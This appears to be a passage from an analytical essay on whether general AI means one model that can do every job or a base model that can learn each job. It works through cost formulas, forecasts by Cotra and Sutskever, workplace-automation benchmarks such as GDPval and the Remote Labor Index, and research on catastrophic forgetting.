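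Fine-tuning from a shared base largely deals with Ngo's point about faculties, because the company trains a model to read, reason and write only once, and all its specialists start with those abilities. A shared base helps less with a task that needs two specialities at once, such as advising a clinic on whether a new scanner qualifies for a tax allowance. Each new profession also still needs a training run, whereas Ngo had in mind a system that learns a new task about as quickly as a person would.

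In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever thinks the term "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI" such as chess programs. Pretraining then reinforced the idea, because more of it made models better at almost everything. He thinks the two ideas together went too far, since by that standard a human isn't an AGI either. People start with a foundation of skills, but they lack a huge amount of knowledge and keep learning. He imagines releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which doesn't know much yet and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

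Patel summed this up as "a mind which can learn to do every single job", and Sutskever agreed. Patel then suggested that copies of one model could take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them at the same time, and combine what they had learned. The result would be one model that could do every job, even if nobody had improved the learning algorithm. Sutskever replied that broad deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, though how rapid was hard to predict. He didn't say whether he expected the copies to merge what they had learned.

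Merging would turn an AI that can learn every job into one that can do every job, but it is an extra assumption. Developers have combined the skills of about a dozen specialists in one model, far fewer than the number of occupations in the economy. Without merging, Sutskever's 15-year-olds each learn only their own job. If learning changes their parameters, they also become many AIs by parameter identity soon after they start work.

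### How forecasters count

Anyone forecasting when advanced AI will arrive has to specify whether a family of specialist models would be enough. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, she defined it as "a software program or set of software programs" that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More precisely, it would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She said she and her colleagues often pictured either a single model or a "cluster of deep learning models" with very similar architectures.

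A base model with many fine-tuned versions fits both wordings if it has the economic effect. Models that a company fine-tunes from one base normally have the same architecture, so they are at least as similar as the models in Cotra's cluster need to be.

Cotra, however, estimated the cost for a narrower case, in which copies of a single trained model run everywhere. She told Filan that this was only a proxy, and that many specialised models might together transform the economy sooner. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she thought an ecosystem of interacting projects might be more likely than a single training run, but found the single run useful as an upper bound.

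Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wrote that to transform the economy on its own, a single model would probably have to "learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human". It would have to replace almost any worker, and workers learn on the job. A pretrained model that a developer has to fine-tune separately for each profession doesn't fit this description, although the whole family of models fine-tuned from it could still meet her definition of transformative AI.

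Tom Davidson, who has also published forecasts of advanced AI, uses a definition that either one system or many can meet, so a family of fine-tuned models could qualify too.

The forecasting site Metaculus is stricter. One of its questions asks when "the first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The system must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a person. It must also be unified, which seems meant to exclude a set of specialists assembled to pass the tests one by one. The company would probably fail this requirement if it entered its code model for one test and its radiology model for another. It would have a better case if software switched adapters on a single base model during the conversation, and a better one still if it had distilled all its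 specialists into one model. A family of fine-tuned models could therefore fulfil Cotra's forecast years before any system met the Metaculus criteria.

### The conditions as a formula

Let *θ*₀ be the parameters of the base, *A* the learning algorithm, and *D*ᵢ the data for job *i*, which may include finished work, rewards and corrections. The model for that job is

*θ*ᵢ = *A*(*θ*₀, *D*ᵢ)

Let *S*ᵢ(*θ*) be the quality of a model's work in job *i*, and *s*ᵢ the standard of a competent professional. The two kinds of generality are then:

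- **Able to do every job:** there is one *θ* such that *S*ᵢ(*θ*) ≥ *s*ᵢ for every *i*.
- **Able to learn every job:** for every *i*, *S*ᵢ(*A*(*θ*₀, *D*ᵢ)) ≥ *s*ᵢ.

A model that can already do every job also meets the second condition, because *A* can leave it unchanged. The reverse isn't true, because the second condition allows a different set of parameters for each job, and there may be no single set that can do them all.

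The work also has to cost less than it does now. Let *C*₀ be the cost of the base, *c*ᵢ the cost of adapting it to job *i* (including collecting the data), *r*ᵢ the cost of running and supervising the result, and *w*ᵢ the cost of having people do the same work over the same period. Then

*C*₀ + Σ(*c*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ) < Σ*w*ᵢ

where the sums cover all the jobs.

The total saving can be large even when some jobs aren't worth automating. Suppose AI saves $10 million in each of 499 occupations, but restoring church organs costs $5 million more with AI than with people. The total saving is still nearly $5 billion, but a company would keep using people to restore organs. Once it has paid for the base, it will add a job only if *c*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ < *w*ᵢ. An AI that could learn every job might therefore not do all of them. The law can also restrict what it does. Even if a model reads scans as well as a radiologist,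 a licensed radiologist may still have to sign the report.

The formula doesn't require that learning change the parameters. An assistant might read a firm's manual, keep a file of notes *m*ᵢ, and consult them while it works. The parameters would stay at *θ*₀, and the pair (*θ*₀, *m*ᵢ) would have to reach the professional standard. One set of parameters could then serve every profession.

*A* can also satisfy the formula without a general model. With enough data for each job, it could ignore *θ*₀ and train a new model from random weights every time. The base model contributes only if it makes the jobs easier to learn.

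### Transfer, feedback and the number of examples

We can measure how much the base helps by comparing the number of examples a model needs with and without it. If a surveying model needs 10 million examples when it starts from random numbers and 10,000 when it starts from *θ*₀, the base reduces the number needed by 99.9%. The reduction comes from skills that transfer, such as reading plans, doing arithmetic and writing clearly.

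In Patel's interview, Sutskever illustrates transfer with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. A model trained this way learns all the techniques, but its skill may not extend to other work.

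Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that the student had the "it" factor. So his analogy describes the property a base would need but doesn't explain how to produce it. Patel suggested that pretraining might be like 10,000 hours of practice that nobody has to arrange separately, because it is already somewhere in the data. If that is right, a model can look well prepared for many jobs and still do poorly at one that its data didn't cover.

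*D*ᵢ also has to contain usable feedback, so that the algorithm can tell good work from bad. Software can check much of a tax return as soon as a model finishes it. The results of a decision to sell a company may take years to appear. Cotra measures this delay by the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience a model needs before its developer can tell whether one way of doing the task is better than another. She estimates the computation for training as

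*C* = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

where *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience, *H* is the horizon in seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters. *KP*^*α* estimates how many horizons' worth of experience the training needs, with *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8.

Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ operations per second and at least 3 billion parameters. On these assumptions, training takes about 65 billion horizons, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost around $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. If the feedback took a year instead of an hour, the same formula would give about $2 trillion. This cost belongs in *C*₀ because it is the cost of producing a model that learns well, not of teaching that model one more game.

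Cotra also lists ways to shorten the wait. A supervisor can reward behaviour now that will pay off later, as parents do with homework and toothbrushing. A model can imitate experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into a long decision. Sometimes a short horizon is good enough. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

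Sutskever expects more from value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had suggested such estimates might be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, but Sutskever was confident that they could be learned with deep learning. He also said that developers could achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly. On that view, a model could still learn a profession in which feedback is delayed, but it would take longer.

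Some work already comes in short pieces with clear results. Cotra's plan for automating customer service calls closely fits the formula *A*(*θ*₀, *D*ᵢ). A developer would pretrain a model on text from the internet, fine-tune it on transcripts of calls, let it answer live calls, and keep improving it with ratings from customers or supervisors. In 2020 she thought that models with short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of paid human work or make it much more efficient. That work would include parts of many jobs, so her estimate doesn't mean that such models could fully take over 5% of occupations.

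The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from however many examples the job provides. A call centre may have millions of recorded calls, but a firm that builds bridges may have only a dozen serious failures to learn from. Cotra compares professional video game players, who train for a few years, with AlphaStar, a program that needed 400,000 years' worth of play to learn StarCraft. OpenAI's Dota program needed 7,000 years' worth. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. People come to a new game after a childhood of seeing, moving and playing other games, so some of the gap may reflect what they already know rather than how efficiently they learn.

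Cotra doubts that researchers will design an algorithm by hand that learns from as few examples as a person does. She expects them to use ordinary training to find a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. The learning algorithm *A* would then be partly inside *θ*₀, so the general model and the training software would no longer be separate. Ngo thought that meta-learning didn't fit naturally into Drexler's picture of specialised services. Drexler has an answer, since he treats learning as one more capability that a system can provide. But if one service could learn every other service's job within a day, there would be little reason to keep the others.

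### Local knowledge, memory and mixed jobs

An accountant who moves to a new firm still knows accountancy, but has to learn which clients pay late, where the old files are and how the senior partner likes reports. Patel guesses that new staff at SSI probably take up to six months to contribute more than they cost. Companies like SSI hire highly skilled people, so presumably much of what new staff lack at first is knowledge of the company.

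A model needs the same kind of knowledge for its *D*ᵢ, and a better learning algorithm can't make up for missing information. Some of this knowledge is in records that a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to send to a developer. Some isn't written down anywhere, so the model has to ask people or watch them work.

What the model learns then has to last. If it learns the partner's preferences on Monday, it must still have them on Friday, after it has worked for other clients. If *θ*ᵢ,ₜ is the model for job *i* after *t* updates, each update gives

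*θ*ᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*θ*ᵢ,ₜ, *D*ᵢ,ₜ)

and *S*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ,ₜ) has to stay at or above *s*ᵢ every time. A single test on the day of release can't show that it will. A fixed model can't lose skills through retraining, but without a saved memory it is like Drexler's expert who can't form new memories. It may solve today's problem brilliantly and have to discover the same facts about the firm again tomorrow.

Many jobs also need several skills. Suppose there are 20 skills and each job needs three of them. There are 1,140 possible combinations, so training a specialist for each would cost $1.14 billion at $1 million apiece. Training one specialist per skill would cost only $20 million, but the company would then have to merge the specialists, distil them, or have them work as a team. A team needs something to divide up the job and combine the results. Ngo expects that an overseer able to do this for new tasks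 would need a broad understanding of the world, which would make it a fairly general AI itself.

### The cost of covering every workplace

Suppose the base costs $1 billion and each adaptation costs $1 million. Leaving aside the cost of running the models, covering 500 occupations would cost

$1 billion + 500 × $1 million = $1.5 billion

or $3 million per occupation. The base accounts for two thirds of the bill, and adding another occupation is cheap.

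Now suppose that these occupations are spread over a million workplaces, and that each workplace needs its own adaptation:

$1 billion + 1,000,000 × $1 million = $1,001 billion

The base model is now only 0.1% of the total cost, so making it free would save little. Halving the cost of each adaptation would save $500 billion.

Most real jobs fall between these two cases, because some of what a model has to learn is common to the whole occupation and the rest is local. Suppose each of the 500 occupations has 2,000 workplaces. If a share *q* of the learning is common, the developer pays for that share once per occupation and for the rest at every workplace. In millions of dollars, the total is

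1,000 + 500 × [*q* + 2,000(1 − *q*)]

| Share of learning common to the occupation | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion |
| 99% | $11.5 billion |
| 90% | $101 billion |
| 0% | $1,001 billion |

Even when 90% of the learning is common, the local 10% accounts for nearly all the cost. If copies combined what they learned, as Patel suggests, only one copy would have to learn each common lesson. This wouldn't help much with local lessons, such as those about one firm's late-paying clients. Firms might also refuse to share lessons that give them an advantage over competitors.

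These figures help test an objection to automating jobs by training models in one skill after another. In the interview, Patel wondered whether developers should stop adding training tasks and instead look for a method that lets a model learn from one task and improve at others. He has also argued, more strongly, that nobody can automate jobs by building in a fixed set of skills.

If each of a million workplaces needs its own $1 million adaptation, the objection has some force, but the $1 trillion total isn't necessarily too much to spend. Suppose each workplace employs 20 people in the occupation at $80,000 a year. Wages across all the workplaces come to $1.6 trillion a year, so replacing all these employees with models would recover the cost of adaptation in under eight months, not counting running costs. With only two such employees per workplace, it would take more than six years.

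How long an adaptation lasts matters just as much. If the work changed enough that every workplace needed a new adaptation every six months, adaptations would cost $2 trillion a year, more than the wages of all 20 million people. By these estimates, a fixed set of skills is a bad way to automate work that differs between small workplaces or keeps changing, but a much better way to automate work that is the same everywhere, such as simple customer service calls.

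The objection also depends on what the fixed set of skills includes. A model with fixed parameters could still be good at reading manuals, asking colleagues questions and keeping notes. Sutskever's 15-year-old also starts with a limited set of skills, but one of them is learning. If a better base model cut the cost of each local adaptation from $1 million to $1,000, adapting it to a million workplaces would cost $1 billion. A developer could spend $100 billion on that base model, a hundred times as much as before, and the total would still be about a tenth of the original $1 trillion.

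## How far do today's models meet those conditions?

An AI can already do every job only if one set of parameters reaches a professional standard in all of them. Nobody has tested a model in every occupation, but two collections of tasks cover many kinds of computer work and give a rough idea of how close the best models come to meeting this condition.

### One model on many kinds of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel from a price list and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The model gets the instructions and any files it needs, and returns finished work. Experts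 compare this work with a professional's version and choose the better one or declare a tie.

The benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score in February 2026 was 74%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and declared a tie in another 14%.

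*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index of the same name, which tests AI on whole freelance projects. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains how it works. Freelancers on Upwork supplied 240 projects they had already completed, with the client's brief, the input files, the finished work and the price. The projects took them 28.9 hours on average, but half took less than 11.5. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

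| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reproduces the ranking of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. On 240 projects, that corresponds to 99 successes for Fable 5.2, 51 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for Astra. Only one project separates second and third place, but Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be luck.

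Some of the rise since 2025 is due to agents being given more resources. At first, each agent had an hour and $30 per project, and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

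These scores don't strictly measure a single set of parameters. In the original set-up, the agents could use separate models to generate images, speech and video, so a success could combine the work of several models. Using other models can also hide an agent's weakness. When asked to design a bathroom in 3D, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude and misshapen 3D model.

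### Why the two scores differ so much

In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, so different standards are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Brand and Burnham offer the length of the projects and the kind of work as explanations. Length seems the weaker one, because the Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates on the index didn't fall as the human working time rose. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

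The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are usually text or Office files, which suit a language model. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that reviewers could judge by looking or listening, so the index has many videos, building plans and 3D models. Making these requires operating graphical software, which current agents do poorly. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers in the test, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes.

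Small weaknesses on individual parts can also make a whole project likely to fail. Suppose a project has 20 parts, a model gets each part right with probability *p* independently of the others, and the client accepts the project only if all 20 are right. The success rate is then *p*²⁰, so raising *p* from 83% to 96% raises the success rate from about 2.4% to about 44%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but this fits Welingelichte Kringen's report that agents still struggle most when many files have to be consistent, as in a house design that must look right from every side.

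Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI can do. GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. The Remote Labor Index draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to appear. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval doesn't cover, such as purchasing manager and environmental scientist, but it reports results only for GDPval's 220 public tasks, so they don't show how well models do in the added occupations.

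Both tests also give the model everything it needs, apart from what it can find on the web. An employee usually has to work out which files matter and whom to ask. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and made them gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of available marks, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the work was good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those newer models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

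Epoch's test comes closest to the condition *S*ᵢ(*θ*) ≥ *s*ᵢ, because the people who set the standard would have to use the results themselves. However, Epoch is one small organisation, and its work is unusual.

### Do specialists still beat generalists?

A general model may fall short of the professional standard in a job where a fine-tuned one would reach it. Medicine was an early test of this, and in 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts and no medical fine-tuning, beat Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions. The two were built on different pretrained models, so the result didn't show how much GPT-4 would have gained from medical fine-tuning.

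Forecasting offers a better comparison. In March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic described an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" For each question, research agents first collected relevant news and background, and the model then gave a probability *p*. The reward depended on the squared error (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the average squared error is

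*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore earns most by giving accurate probabilities, and overconfident guesses cost it reward.

Mantic tested the trained model on questions from a 2025 tournament, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6, below all the leading general models in the comparison, to 45.8, marginally above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro.

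The 7-point gain is more convincing than the narrow lead. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the tournament. The test questions were new to the model, but it may have learned about the period from the other questions, and the general models did not have that advantage. The general models are also old by now, and one from late 2026 might well be ahead again.

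Smaller forecasting models have improved in similar ways. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that matched or beat the leading models of its day. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, which had no extra training.

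But fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* (2026) reports on a forecasting bot that combined a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini with a team of agents. It scored higher than a simpler baseline on numeric questions (14.59 points to 9.25), but lower on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 to 2.4) and lower overall. The sample was small, and the bot differed from the baseline in more than its training, so we can't attribute the worse overall result to fine-tuning.

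OpenAI sells a specialist for biology and drug research, GPT-Rosalind. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), from April, it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research work such as finding papers and designing protocols. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares an updated version with GPT-5.5:

| Kind of work | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
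|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Help with laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% |

Rosalind, the specialist, beat GPT-5.5 on all three tests, but by only 1.2 to 7.4 points, and OpenAI designed the tests. The two announcements don't identify Rosalind's pretrained model or its training data, so this isn't a controlled test of fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's best general model, so a fairer comparison for a drug company in late 2026 would be between Rosalind and GPT-6 Astra.

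In robotics, a general model may already have overtaken most specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 outperformed most AI systems designed to control robots. Anthropic also says the model's skills with physical robots improved, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and some specialists may still be better.

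On this evidence, fine-tuning can bring a cheaper model up to the level of the leaders in one field, but it rarely puts it far ahead of them. A fine-tuned model can still be useful because it makes different mistakes. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from its fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro brought little benefit because their predictions were so similar.

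### Learning a new job without losing an old one

A model that learns one task after another may get worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it by teaching language models new facts and then testing them on general-knowledge questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with an adapter, and by 11% when the researchers used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. All three methods taught the new facts about equally well.

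The kind of training also makes a difference. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. One way to see why this might happen is to measure how far training moves the model's probabilities. Suppose a question has two correct answers, worded differently. The base model gives the first with probability 0.30, the second with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers but keeps the two correct ones in proportion, the distance from the old probabilities, on the measure that on-policy distillation uses, is

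−ln(0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2

Now suppose every supervised example has the second wording, and training makes the model always use it. The distance is then −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6. Both models answer correctly every time, but the supervised one has moved much further from the base, and in a real network such a move is more likely to disturb other skills. This fits Shiromani's finding that reinforcement learning moved parameters far less than supervised fine-tuning did.

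Training a model for one job can even help it with another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast, and the model also made fewer false statements on a separate test of factual questions.

But reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. If a hospital changed its referral procedure yesterday, the model is unlikely to produce the new procedure by chance, so rewards alone won't teach it. The developer would have to train the model on examples of the new procedure, with more risk of forgetting, or describe the procedure in its prompt.

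New versions of commercial models can also get worse at some work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has its own version of GDPval that compares models with one another rather than with people. On this test, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's in about 44% of comparisons. But Astra gained about 90 points on a test of projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files.

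That isn't clear evidence of forgetting, because Astra may have a different base and took fewer steps per task (24 versus 45). Whatever the cause, a firm that upgrades automatically would still have to retest the model on its own work after every upgrade.

### Parameters, context and memory

Retraining is only one way to give a model knowledge about a job. The knowledge can also go into the context or into an external memory of saved notes. Suppose 500 firms use one general model and each has its own procedures:

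| Where the procedures are | How a firm adds one | Main weakness | What exists in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | further training | may damage other skills | 500 sets of parameters, or one base with 500 adapters |
| Context | put it in the prompt | the instance loses it when it ends | one set of parameters, many instances |
| External memory | write a note | the instance has to find the right note | one set of parameters, 500 memories |

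In Mantic's experiment, context and tools mattered more than training. Without the collected research and Mantic's forecasting tools, gpt-oss-120b gained only 3 points from training and never reached the score that the untrained model got with them. Training added 7 points when the model had the research and tools, and this combination worked best. A company choosing where to spend its money could reasonably start by giving the general model better information.

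A model's context can now hold much of a job's written knowledge. thezvi cites a copy of the standing instructions for Fable 5.2 that is 950,000 characters long, very roughly 160,000 words. The cost of including such text recurs with every task, though it can be small. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input. Storing the processed text for reuse adds 25%, and each later read of the stored copy is discounted by 90%. A handbook of 100,000 tokens would cost $1.25 to read and store the first time and 10 cents for each later read, or about $5,000 for 50,000 tasks a year if the stored copy were always available.

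A model with external memory can improve through practice while its parameters stay the same. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot. The model gets five practice attempts at each task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then must do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. Whatever it has learned about the task is in those files, so another copy of the model could use them to start with the same experience.

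Where the procedures are stored affects how many systems there are. If they are in the parameters, the 500 firms have 500 models by parameter identity. If they are in external memories, the firms share one model by parameter identity but have 500 AIs by the memory criterion. Procedures in external memories are also easier to remove, since deleting a note requires no retraining, and no firm's notes can damage another's.

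### The conditions one by one

None of the conditions is fully met across all professions, and for some of them there is hardly any evidence.

| Condition | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One set of parameters does every job | not met | Fable 5.2 fell short on 58.7% of the freelance projects |
| The base can learn every job | partly met | gains in forecasting and probably biology, most occupations untested |
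| Skills transfer to new jobs | partly met | one model serves many occupations, but its training data are mostly secret |
| The job gives usable feedback | partly met | good for past events and checkable work |
| A few examples are enough | unmeasured | Mantic used about 10,000 questions |
| The model learns local facts | partly met | 65% of the marks on Epoch's work |
| Skills combine in one job | partly met | some whole projects succeed, but many still fail |
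| What it learns lasts through repeated updates | unmeasured for jobs | laboratory tests find forgetting |
| The whole costs less than people | unmeasured | only costs for separate tasks |

Mantic avoided slow feedback by training on events that happened after the base model's knowledge ended but before training began, so the outcomes were already on record. The same method could work for loan defaults or insurance claims. It is less useful where the model's own decisions would have changed the outcome, as in managing a company, because the records show only what happened after someone else's decisions.

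The cost condition is hard to judge from a success rate. Suppose a client tries an AI first and pays a freelancer the full price *w* if it fails. With a budget of $150 and a success rate of 41.3%, this saves money only if

150 + 0.587*w* < *w*

or if *w* is more than about $363. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600, but the median cost only $200. For the median project, hiring the freelancer at once would be cheaper. (The $150 was the limit for Fable 5 in July. Fable 5.2 may need less, and it may succeed more often on cheap projects than on expensive ones.)

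That calculation also assumes that the client can recognise a failure at no cost. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this step with an AI judge, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice the misshapen bathroom, for example. As long as people have to do this checking, the running cost *r*ᵢ includes their wages.

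### Are specialists obsolete, or is learning still missing?

General models may be making specialist models unnecessary. On the Remote Labor Index, whose projects range from music to architecture, Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only ten weeks earlier. The Center for AI Safety calculates that the best score has doubled every three months, though it can't exceed 100%. If the next general model brings a bigger improvement than a year of fine-tuning, a company has little reason to maintain its own radiology, tax and code models.

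The business professor Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, comes close to this view. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He asked the model to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It compared 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales representatives. Mollick still found important gaps in many kinds of work, and his definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of their many tasks.

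Developers may also still be training specialists that customers never see. DeepSeek trained separate specialists and then distilled them into one general model, and other developers do the same. When one model replaces ten for a customer, it may combine the results of ten rounds of specialist training. In that case, the developer still needs specialists even though the customer doesn't.

On the other reading, learning on the job is still missing, and better scores on separate tasks won't provide it. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a model receives one set of instructions and submits its work for grading. It has no chance to ask the client what went wrong or to do better on the next project for the same client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the work, not that AI takes over whole professions. A new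 employee who met the standard on 41% of projects in the first week would normally do better by the tenth week, while a model with fixed parameters and no saved notes would, on average, not improve.

I don't think these readings conflict as much as they seem to, because they describe different kinds of work.

Almost everything a designer needs to know to make a logo is common to the occupation, so a fixed general model can be enough. An accountant's value depends partly on knowing one firm's clients and habits, and it is hard to tell from scores on separate tasks whether a model could learn those. A more useful experiment would be to give one model a real job in several offices for six months, let it save notes in only some of them, and compare its mistakes each month with those of new employees.
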